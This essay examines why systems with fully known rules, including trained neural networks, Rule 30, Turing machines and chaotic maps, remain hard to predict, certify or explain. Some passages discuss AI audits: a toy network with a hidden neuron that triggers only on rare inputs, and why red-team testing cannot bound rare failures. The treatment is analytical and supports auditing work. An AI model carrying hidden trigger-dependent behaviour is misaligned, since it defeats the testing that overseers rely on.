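# Systems whose every rule is known but whose behaviour is hard to understand, and what full access to a neural network's internals buys

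## What it means to know every rule of a system

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. People write the procedure, but the numbers in it come from training, in which a computer tries the network on many examples and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until most of the outputs are right. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, an essay for neuroscientists, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its builders can read all of its millions of numbers and inspect anything that happens inside it while it processes a picture. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except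 by pointing to the numbers.

Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that engineers understand the matrices (grids of numbers) that make up a network, the calculus behind the training, and the objective, which for a language model is to predict the next word or piece of a word. But they lack an account of the model that training produces. Nobody can work out from the training code which poem the finished model will write.

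A trained network is a fully specified system, meaning that all its low-level rules and starting values are written down, so a computer can run it step by step. Other examples are grid patterns that grow from a one-line rule, equations for the weather, proofs too long for any mathematician to read, old business software, and a microprocessor from the 1970s. What the owner of such a system can do with it depends on what "knowing how it works" means, which is easier to define using a very small network as an example.

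### A network worked by hand

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the numbers the neurons produce, called activations, change with every input.

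Take a network with two inputs, one layer of two neurons, and an output that adds the two activations:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The network has six weights: 1 and −1 for the first neuron, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the output. On the inputs 3 and 5, the first neuron gets 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The second gets 5 − 3 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is 2. On 5 and 3, the activations swap and the output is again 2. On two equal numbers, it is 0. The network computes the distance between its inputs, and the weights show why. The two neurons get differences that are always each other's negatives, so ReLU keeps the positive one and turns the negative one into 0.

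An image classifier does this kind of calculation with millions of weights and many layers, though the individual steps are hardly any harder. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

### Complete access and black-box access

Someone with complete access to a system can read, run and alter every part of it, while someone with black-box access can only choose inputs and look at outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing, and use "white-box" for full access to a network's weights and activations, including the freedom to train it further. There are many levels of access in between, such as seeing some activations but not the weights. They use a separate category, "outside-the-box", for the training data, documentation and records of how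 the developer built the system, all of which a person can lack even with every weight of the network.

Outside evaluators of the leading AI models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The distance network illustrates what they can miss. Suppose it had a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 1000), whose value was included in the output. (The −1000 is a bias, a constant that most networks add to each sum.) The new neuron would contribute nothing as long as the first input stayed at or below 1,000. A black-box tester who never went higher could try a million pairs and get the correct distance every time. Someone reading the weights would see the extra neuron at once, though partly because there are only three neurons. Among millions, it would still be visible but easy to miss.

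Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system completely from its inputs and outputs alone, and that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding hidden behaviours that only unusual inputs trigger. This is a good argument against relying on black-box access, but it doesn't show that complete access is enough, since an evaluator who uses the weights only to run the network more often faces the same number of possible inputs.

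### Four things one might want

To *reproduce* a system's behaviour is to run it on a given input and get the same behaviour. Complete access makes this possible almost by definition. To *predict ahead* is to find out what the system will do by a method that takes less work than running it. To *certify* is to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, not only for those someone has tried. A property is an exact statement about behaviour that is either true or false. To *explain* is to say why the system behaves as it does, in an account shorter than the full list of steps.

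All four aims can be achieved for the original distance network. Anyone can run it, and can predict its output with less work than the network does by doing one subtraction and dropping the sign. A line of algebra proves that inputs between 0 and 10 never give an output above 10, and "it computes a distance" explains the network. For most systems, only some of these aims can be achieved, in almost any combination.

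Suppose a programmer tosses a coin 1,000 times, stores the results in a table, and writes a program that takes a number from 1 to 1,000 and prints the matching toss. Anyone with the table can reproduce the program's behaviour and check whether twenty consecutive entries are ever all heads. But there is almost certainly nothing to explain, because nearly all such tables have no description much shorter than themselves, and predicting an entry takes at least as much work as looking it up. If the program instead counts the heads, one sentence explains it completely, but nobody can get the total with less work than the program does, because the total depends on every toss.

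Proving that a system has some property can require almost no understanding of how it works. Suppose a program has a million lines that nobody can follow, but only the last line prints anything, and it prints the result or 100, whichever is smaller. That line is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 100. Predicting a system's behaviour can also require no understanding of how it works. A clerk who watches a sealed machine print the same twelve numbers over and over can quickly predict the millionth number, without knowing the mechanism or having proof that the pattern will last.

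Of the four, Lillicrap and Kording doubt explanation most, because of how long an explanation might have to be. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. The board game Go has, they estimate, around 10^1600 reasonably probable games, and nobody has found a compact way to say how good a position is. They expect networks that recognise objects to be more like Go, because most of what such a network holds is particular facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them, which can't be worked out from a general principle. At the time, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier for a person to understand.

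This is a strong reason to expect no short account of everything a network does, but a weaker reason to give up on partial accounts, since an explanation of how a network separates cats from dogs need not include the facts about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day find a language in which trained networks have compact descriptions, or prove that none exists.

Researchers still disagree about how near that day is. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are legible after all and that the field had misread its early evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, replied that researchers understand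 less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. The two claims may be compatible, because a person might be able to read any neuron on request and still be unable to explain what billions of them do together.

### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

A language model takes its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens and its input is exactly 1,000 tokens long, the number of possible inputs is

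$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

For each of these, one pass through the network gives one fixed result, a list of probabilities for the next token. So any question about a single pass, such as whether some input makes a certain word the likeliest continuation, has a sure method of answer: try all the inputs. No one will ever use it. A machine that checked a billion billion inputs a second for 30 billion years would get through about 10^36 of them. (Systems that may run for ever can be worse off still, because for some of them no method settles every such question even in principle, a barrier called undecidability.)

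Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, complained that philosophers of science too often dismiss such limits by imagining a computer that takes no time at all. He pointed out that a weather forecast has to be ready before the weather arrives. This requirement is only about time, and it is weaker than predicting ahead as defined above. A fast enough computer can finish a full simulation of tomorrow's weather tonight, which counts as a prediction in Humphreys's sense even though it uses no shortcut.

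A network with 10^4699 possible inputs cannot be certified by checking them one at a time, but a proof might still cover them all. The distance network accepts infinitely many pairs of numbers, and one line of algebra covers every pair. A proof about a large network has to use some structure in the weights that lets it treat vast numbers of inputs at once. Whether a given network has such structure depends on that network and cannot be determined by counting its inputs.

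### What random testing gives

Without a proof, the average behaviour of a system is usually estimated by sampling, which means running it on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. The typical error is σ/√N, where N is the number of runs and σ measures how much the result varies from one input to another. If a model answers wrongly on 20% of inputs, 100 runs will typically estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within 0.4. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs. The error doesn't depend on the number of *possible* inputs, so sampling works as well on 10^4699 inputs as on a million. It also needs only black-box access. This makes it the natural baseline for mechanistic estimates, which deduce the average from a network's structure instead of from sample runs. Mechanistic estimates are worth using only where they do better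 than sampling for the same amount of computing.

Rare failures are harder. Suppose N independent trials produce none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, for small p,

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/N serves as an upper limit with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for N above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely cited test set, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them may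 still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also worked out how often a flawed model would pass without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in every 100,000 requests would fail ten times a day if it handled a million requests daily, yet it would pass the 520-prompt test almost every time. Test sets also provide less evidence than their length suggests, because they often contain many variants of one prompt. With 25 variants in each family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur puts the effective number of trials at about 29% of the number of prompts.

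The bound's other weakness is that it holds only for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and more trials can't fix that. Kaur argues that if all the failures occur on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up almost all of real use, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on failures in use. The distance network with its extra neuron is such a case for a tester who draws inputs below 1,000. An attacker picks inputs on purpose and has no reason to follow the tester's distribution.

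### Epistemic opacity

A person can know every rule of a system and still not understand it, a condition philosophers call epistemic opacity. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge, and as essentially opaque if, given the kind of being the person is, they never could. He had in mind scientific simulations, whose steps are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to follow. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replied that speed is not the obstacle, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for its user to follow, yet the user can check it afterwards in the logs. Creel added that stepping through a long program, even over a lifetime, may not reveal how the steps combine to produce the result.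 Creel distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a system carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code implements that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data), and holds that each can exist without the others. For example, a patient person with the weights and a picture can trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network through to the final label and still not know what procedure the network has learned for telling pictures apart. Creel counts this as a lack of functional transparency.

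## Cellular automata and small Turing machines

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change colour together, step after step, by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, there is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule has to give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who also founded a software company, began to study them in the early 1980s and has written most about Rule 30. With 1 for black and 0 for white, this is the whole of it:

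| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second line, read as a binary number, is 30. The same table fits into one formula:

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left XOR (centre OR right)}$$

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. From a single black cell in an endless white row, the rule produces these rows:

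```
step 0       1
step 1      111
step 2     11001
step 3    1101111
step 4   110010001
step 5  11011110111
```

The middle cell of step 2, for example, has three black cells above it, so it becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. Later steps can be worked out by hand in the same way. Regular stripes form along the left side of the growing triangle, but the right side stays irregular, and the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) looks like coin tosses. Wolfram's company used a version of the rule for many years to generate random numbers for its software.

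### A rule with a shortcut

Rule 90 is just as short. The new cell is left XOR right, and the centre cell plays no part. Its pattern from one black cell is a version of Pascal's triangle, in which every number is the sum of the two above it. XOR is addition that keeps track only of odd and even, so Rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers black and the even ones white. The numbers in that triangle are the binomial coefficients, for which there is a formula. As Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, his book of 2002, explains, the cell n places to the right of the centre at step t is black exactly when

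$$\binom{t}{(t+n)/2} \text{ is odd,}$$

and it is white whenever t + n is an odd number. Nobody even has to work out the coefficient. The coefficient "t choose k" is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of t.

When Rule 90 starts from a single black cell, the number of black cells at step t is 2 raised to the number of 1s in t's binary form. After 1,023 steps (1111111111 in binary) there are 1,024 black cells. One step later, at 1,024 (10000000000), only two are left, each 1,024 places from the centre. Running the rule that far takes about a million cell updates, but the formula needs only the eleven binary digits of 1,024. We can therefore predict Rule 90's behaviour without running it, prove things about it that hold at every step, and explain in a sentence why it draws nested triangles.

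Rule 30 and Rule 90 are more alike than their patterns are. Let p, q and r be the left, centre and right cells, with black as 1 and white as 0. Under Rule 30, the new cell is black when p + q + r + qr is odd. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150. In Rules 90 and 150, the pattern that grows from several black cells is the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns that grow from each one alone. The known way of jumping ahead to a later step relies on this property, which Rule 30 lacks because of the product.

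### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when predicting what it will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself takes. The motion of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any date without tracing the orbit in between. With an irreducible system, even someone who knows every rule and every starting value can't get the answer much sooner than by running it. This differs from chaos, where prediction fails because nobody knows the starting values exactly.

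Wolfram has one solid argument that some systems have no general shortcut for predicting their behaviour. A universal system can imitate any other computing system, given a suitable starting state. If some device could always predict a universal system faster than the system runs, the universal system could imitate that device, and the device would have to predict itself faster than it runs. Wolfram concludes that nothing can *systematically* predict a universal system faster than it runs. The argument covers all the starting states of a universal system taken together, so it leaves open whether a particular one, such as a single black cell, has a shortcut.

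To extend this to Rule 30, Wolfram relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) objects that Wolfram neither precisely defines "as many steps" nor formally proves the claim.

The missing definition matters because shortcuts come in degrees. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n. A program that doubles the total each time needs n steps, and one that computes 2ⁿ by repeated squaring needs a number of steps proportional to log n. The second program takes far fewer steps than the first, but it still computes every generation. Whether the colony is "reducible"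 depends on how much faster a program must be to count as a shortcut.

### Three questions about one column

In Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the demand is definite. He offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the middle column that grows from one black cell:

1. Does the column never become periodic, however long it runs?
2. Do black and white each make up half of it in the long run?
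3. Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to n?

Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, and Wolfram knew of no method whose work grows as a smaller power of n. He strongly suspects that the answer to the third question is yes. A yes would also settle the first question, because a column that became periodic would be easy to compute from then on.

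Computers have produced a billion cells of the column, and 500,025,038 of them are black. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss an even split by about 16,000, so an excess of 25,038 is unremarkable. But the first billion cells aren't a random sample of an endless column, and a pattern can hold for a long time before it fails. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for 251 steps and then appears to stay one colour for good. A standard estimate of the number of primes below n is too high for every n that anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some n below 10³¹⁷.

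If the starting row is random, the second question becomes easy. The colour of a cell at step t depends partly on the starting cell t places to its left, and changing only that starting cell always changes the result, because Rule 30 applies XOR to the left neighbour. The possible starts therefore form pairs in which one gives black and the other white, so exactly half of them give black. This proves a result about the average over all starts, but does not answer the question for the start that the prize concerns.

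The best partial answers to the first question come from running the rule sideways. The formula can be turned around to give

$$\text{left} = \text{new cell XOR (centre OR right)},$$

so two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, and that one determines the next, and so on. Erica Jen used this in 1986 to prove that no two columns can both become periodic. If two neighbouring columns repeated from some step onward, every column to their left would repeat with the same period from the same step. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than that whole period before the edge of the triangle reaches it and turns it black, which a repeating column could not do.

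Nobody has extended Jen's argument to a single column, but *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) settled the simplest case. From any start with a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column stays one colour for good. If a column stayed white, the sideways formula would make its left neighbour equal to its right neighbour at every step. Condrey shows that this requires a row in which every second cell is black, endlessly to the left, and a finite start never produces such a row. If a column stayed black, the formula would make the column to its left stay white, which has just been ruled out. Under Rule 90, a column can stay white for good. If the start has one black cell next to the column on each side, the two halves remain mirror images, so the XOR of the column's two neighbours is always 0.

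The next case, a column that ends up alternating between two colours, was still open. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page by enthusiasts working on the first question, listed all three questions as open in October 2026.

On the third question, researchers can so far rule out only small machines of particular kinds. In Rule 150, the column next to the middle takes very little computation, because its value at step n depends only on whether the number of zeros at the end of n's binary form is even or odd. A machine with a handful of internal states can work this out while reading the digits. For Rule 30's middle column, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that any such machine needs at least 8,191 states if it reads the lowest digit first. A machine with more states, or another kind of shortcut, might still exist, so irreducibility remains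 unproved for Rule 30, even though it is the standard example.

### Rule 110 and questions no method can settle

Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. Its patterns contain small structures that drift across a repeating background and change when they collide. In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), Cook proved Wolfram's 1985 conjecture that Rule 110 is universal.

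The proof shows that Rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, which is simpler than a modern computer. A cyclic tag system consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words that it uses in rotation. At every step it deletes the first symbol of the string, and if that symbol was a 1, it adds the current word to the end. With the right words, such a system can carry out any computation. In Rule 110, groups of drifting structures stand for the symbols. Some groups contain the same structures and differ only in the spacing between those structures, as Wolfram Science's *The rule 110 cellular automaton* describes. Collisions between the groups delete symbols and add words.

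A universal system has the same limits as computers in general, and Alan Turing identified the most famous of these in the 1930s. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs for ever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist. The question of which programs stop, called the halting problem, is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single method answers every case correctly.

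A starting row of Rule 110 can encode any program, and a certain drifting structure can appear when that program stops. No method can therefore determine for every starting row whether the structure will ever appear, even with the complete rule table and the complete row. But the construction needs an infinite row with repeating patterns on both sides, and according to Esolang's wiki page *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal from a finite start.

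Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the limit to nearly everything one might want to certify about programs. It covers any property of what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property, because that method could be used to solve the halting problem. For example, suppose someone had a perfect checker for "this program never prints 3". To find out whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then prints 3. The new program prints 3 exactly if P stops, so the checker's result would determine whether P stops.

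Both theorems are about methods that must work for *every* program. Programmers often prove individual programs correct, and they can avoid the hard cases by writing with a proof in mind.

Nobody knows whether Rule 30 is also universal. Wolfram believes it is, but its patterns have no obvious parts from which to build a computer. In *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026) put variables into a few cells of the starting row, so that every later cell becomes a logical function of those variables. Five variables have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible functions, and they found that a single run of Rule 30 from a simple start produces all of them somewhere. The same result for six or more variables is a conjecture. This isn't universality in Cook's sense, because nobody supplies a program and the rule dictates where each function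 appears.

### The busy beaver

Undecidability affects even very small programs. A Turing machine is a model computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short list of internal states. A table lists, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken on a blank tape by any machine with n states and two symbols that eventually stops. Someone who knew S(n) could solve the halting problem for all these machines by running each one for S(n) steps, since any machine still running after that will never stop, so no program can compute S(n) for every n.

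The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Showing that no other five-state machine does better was harder, because there are about 17 trillion possible tables and every machine that runs longer had to be proved never to stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof, and Coq, a program that checks each logical step, verified all of it. Removing duplicates and irrelevant variants had left about 181 million machines. A few general methods, such as detecting that a machine repeats itself, settled most of these, and a small number needed proofs of their own.

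With six states, a machine can run into unsolved mathematics. One of them, which members of the same community found in 2024 and named Antihydra, in effect starts from the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down:

$$8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, \ldots$$

The machine stops if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Eight of the twelve numbers above are even, so it is already some way from stopping. If odd and even came up like fair coin tosses, the chance of its ever stopping from here would be about 1 in 500, and would keep shrinking as the even numbers built up their lead. But a fixed rule determines the numbers, and there was no known way to prove that they behave even roughly like coin tosses. In the prize announcement, Wolfram compares Rule 30 with a closely related problem, the distribution of the fractional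 parts of the powers of 3/2, which mathematicians had failed to solve for at least half a century.

Antihydra also shows that explaining a system doesn't always make it possible to predict what it will do. Two sentences describe everything that matters about how the machine behaves, but no one can tell from them whether it stops.

### Predicting less than everything

Predicting what a system will do rarely requires the exact colour of every cell. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether elementary cellular automata become predictable when some of the detail is ignored. They grouped the cells into blocks of two, three or four and gave each block a single new colour based on its contents, so that blocks with different contents could share a colour. Then they searched for a rule that works directly on the new colours. A rule counted only if recolouring the blocks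 and then running it for one step gave the same result, from every starting pattern, as running the original rule for as many steps as there are cells in a block and then recolouring.

In Rule 90, for example, cells can be grouped in pairs, with a pair coloured black if exactly one of its two cells is black. Two steps of Rule 90 replace each cell by the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right, so a pair's new colour is the XOR of the colours of the pairs on either side. The pairs therefore follow Rule 90 too, with half as many cells and half as many steps.

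Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser rule of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, including Rule 110, which is universal. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped, sixteen rules in all. Larger blocks might work for these, but searching them quickly takes too much computation.

The count is good evidence that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have large-scale behaviour that follows a simpler law. It is weaker evidence that one can predict any feature of interest, because the recolouring must suit the rule and may discard that feature. For example, a coarse version of Rule 110 that is simple enough to predict cannot reveal whether an arbitrary program stops.

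Tabatabaei Ghomi reaches a similar conclusion by argument. If irreducibility means that a system is subject to the halting problem, no single algorithm predicts every case, but many algorithms might each predict a broad range of cases. If it means that no faster algorithm gives the system's exact state, it rules out only long-term predictions with perfect accuracy, which scientists almost never seek. By that standard, practically every natural process would be "unpredictable", so the word would no longer distinguish anything.

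Rule 30's overall statistics seem easier to predict than its individual cells. Nobody can name the colour of the trillionth cell in the centre column without an enormous computation, but a forecast that about half of the column's next million cells will be black is very likely to succeed. The forecast isn't guaranteed, because the second Rule 30 prize question, whether black and white occur equally often on average in that column, is unanswered.

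### Does the idea extend to trained networks?

Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that training picks out, from the huge variety of possible computations, a complicated one that happens to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. Because of irreducibility, he says, nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, though shorter accounts will exist for limited "pockets" of its behaviour.

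Wolfram's evidence comes from small systems that he trained himself. In one, each cell in a grid could follow either of two simple rules. A program changed one randomly chosen cell's rule at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. The goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. The program reached this goal repeatedly, by different routes, and Wolfram could identify no mechanism in most of the solutions. He could construct a simple solution by hand by placing the second rule in one particular cell, but the random search would not normally find it.

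These experiments make it plausible that training can produce a working system with no tidy design. The argument from there to irreducibility in real networks has several steps, some weaker than others.

Irreducibility concerns processes that continue indefinitely. The claim about Rule 30 is that the work of finding the nth cell grows at least in proportion to n. A single pass through a network has no such n, because a network with 100 layers does 100 layers of arithmetic on every input and then stops. For the same reason, the halting problem and Rice's theorem don't apply to a single pass over a finite set of inputs, where trying every input would answer any question in principle. A much smaller computation might still give the same outputs. This was partly true of the image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording discussed, which researchers could compress a good deal before the classifiers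 stopped working.

Wolfram's picture of training as a search for anything that happens to work also leaves out the need to generalize. A network is useful only if it does well on inputs that were not among its training examples, which requires it to pick up some regularity that old and new inputs share. Training fails where there is no regularity to find. Wolfram reported in 2019 that he had tried to train a neural network to compute Rule 30's middle column with less work and had no success. The tasks that networks do well are therefore disproportionately those that have shortcuts. This is a reason to expect some order in *what* a trained network computes, but *how* it computes it may still be a mess, as in Wolfram's grids. It is therefore a better reason to expect that a network's behaviour can be predicted than that it can be explained.

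Irreducibility also does not by itself rule out an explanation. The program in the previous section that counts the heads among 1,000 recorded coin tosses has no shortcut, but one sentence explains it completely. Wolfram partly concedes this by allowing for pockets of reducibility, and one pocket may be enough for someone who wants to know, say, why a network mistakes one road sign for another.

Nobody has proved that any trained network is computationally irreducible. Such a proof would be surprising, since the same question is still open for a cellular automaton whose rule has eight entries.

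Wolfram's case is stronger for language models that write long texts. Such a model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the result, so the number of passes is not fixed. This loop is enough for universality. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes software that takes the table of any Turing machine and computes, without training, the weights of a network that imitates it. One of its designs is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and each pass through it carries out one step of the machine. For a machine with six states and five symbols that checks whether brackets match, the network represents each step as a list of 59 numbers. Bates also surveys a construction by Li and Wang that can imitate any Turing machine with a network of fixed size and precision, provided the network can take in a long enough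 stretch of text.

Real language models can take in only a limited length of text, so they are finite systems, and every question about them has an answer in principle. Even if some weights provably make a network universal, training may not find them. Still, the loop lets a model carry out long calculations. Suppose a model works out the 500th cell of Rule 30's middle column by writing out every row without a mistake. Anyone who wants to predict its answer with less work has to find a shortcut for Rule 30. Predicting only that the answer will be either "black" or "white", or that the text will be long, doesn't require a shortcut.

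Bates's networks are also an exception to Wolfram's expectation that networks have no general explanation, but only because a person designed them. Every weight in the transformer has a known purpose, such as adding two binary digits or looking up the last symbol written at a given position on the tape. If the network simulates Antihydra, a reader can understand the whole design and still not know whether it will ever stop.

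## Chaotic systems and rounding errors

Someone who runs Rule 30 knows its starting row exactly, so the only obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation. Weather forecasters also can't measure the temperature and motion of all the air on Earth exactly, and small errors in the measurements grow quickly.

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, stays within bounds without settling into a repeating cycle, and drives almost any two nearby starts apart exponentially fast. If the distance between two paths is δ₀ at the beginning, then at time t it is about

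$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

as long as it remains small. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. If λ is negative, they shrink instead.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecast is useful while its error stays below some tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) = Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

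Better measurements extend the prediction horizon only a little, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error δ₀. Making δ₀ a thousand times smaller adds about 6.9/λ to the horizon, whatever its original length.

For an example, take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it by 4x(1 − x), and repeat. From 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.9943. The errors are easier to follow if we write x as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1. Then

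$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\cos^2(\pi\theta) = \sin^2(2\pi\theta),$$

so each step simply doubles θ and drops the whole-number part, if there is one. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left. Someone who knows the first ten binary digits of θ therefore loses one per step:

```
step 0     0.1011001110???
step 1     0.011001110???
step 5     0.01110???
step 10    0.???
```

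An error in θ doubles at every step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the size of a rounding error in the standard 64-bit number format, grows to the size of the whole range after ln(10¹⁶)/ln 2 ≈ 53 steps. Making the starting value a thousand times more accurate adds about ten steps.

Yet this map has a shortcut. After n steps, θ is the fractional part of 2ⁿ times its starting value. From 1/7 it goes to 2/7, then 4/7, then back to 1/7, so after a trillion steps it is at 2/7. A computer that runs the map step by step from 1/7 in 64-bit arithmetic will have left this cycle after fifty-odd steps. Chaos is therefore a different obstacle from the one in Rule 30, where the starting state is known exactly but there is no known shortcut.

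### What can still be predicted

If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it is still equally likely to be anywhere after doubling. In terms of x, this even spread becomes the density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

For almost every start, the share of steps that the path spends in an interval approaches the area under this curve over that interval. The exceptions are special starts such as θ = 1/7. The path typically spends about 20.5% of its steps below 0.1 and as many above 0.9, but only 12.8% between 0.4 and 0.6. So someone who can't predict where the path will be at step 100 can still predict quite accurately how often it will be below 0.1 over the next million steps.

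Climate can be predicted much further ahead than weather. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but it is easy to predict that July will be warmer than January, and by roughly how much.

Chaos alone doesn't guarantee stable averages, though. A line of trigonometry gives the averages for the map above, but for most chaotic systems the evidence for stable averages comes from simulation, and a simulated path departs from the true one once rounding errors have grown.

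### Lorenz's attractor and Moore's particle

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a crude model of the atmosphere with three variables:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = 28x - y - xz, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

A dot means the rate of change. In simulations, nearly all paths approach the same two-winged shape, the Lorenz attractor, and circle around it without repeating. But the simulations couldn't rule out that the true paths end in a very long cycle. The mathematician Stephen Smale included this question in his list of problems for the twenty-first century.

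*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) settled that problem with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. To three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and its square becomes the interval from 0.110 to 0.112. Rounding makes the intervals wider, but the true value never falls outside them.

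Tucker covered part of a plane through the attractor with small rectangles. For each rectangle, a program computed boxes containing every path that starts there, until the paths returned to the plane. It split any box that grew too large. Every path landed inside the region the rectangles cover, so paths from that region stay near the attractor. The program also bounded how much small differences stretch along the way, and found enough stretching to prove that nearby paths separate exponentially. Close to the origin, where paths almost stop, Tucker used algebraic estimates instead.

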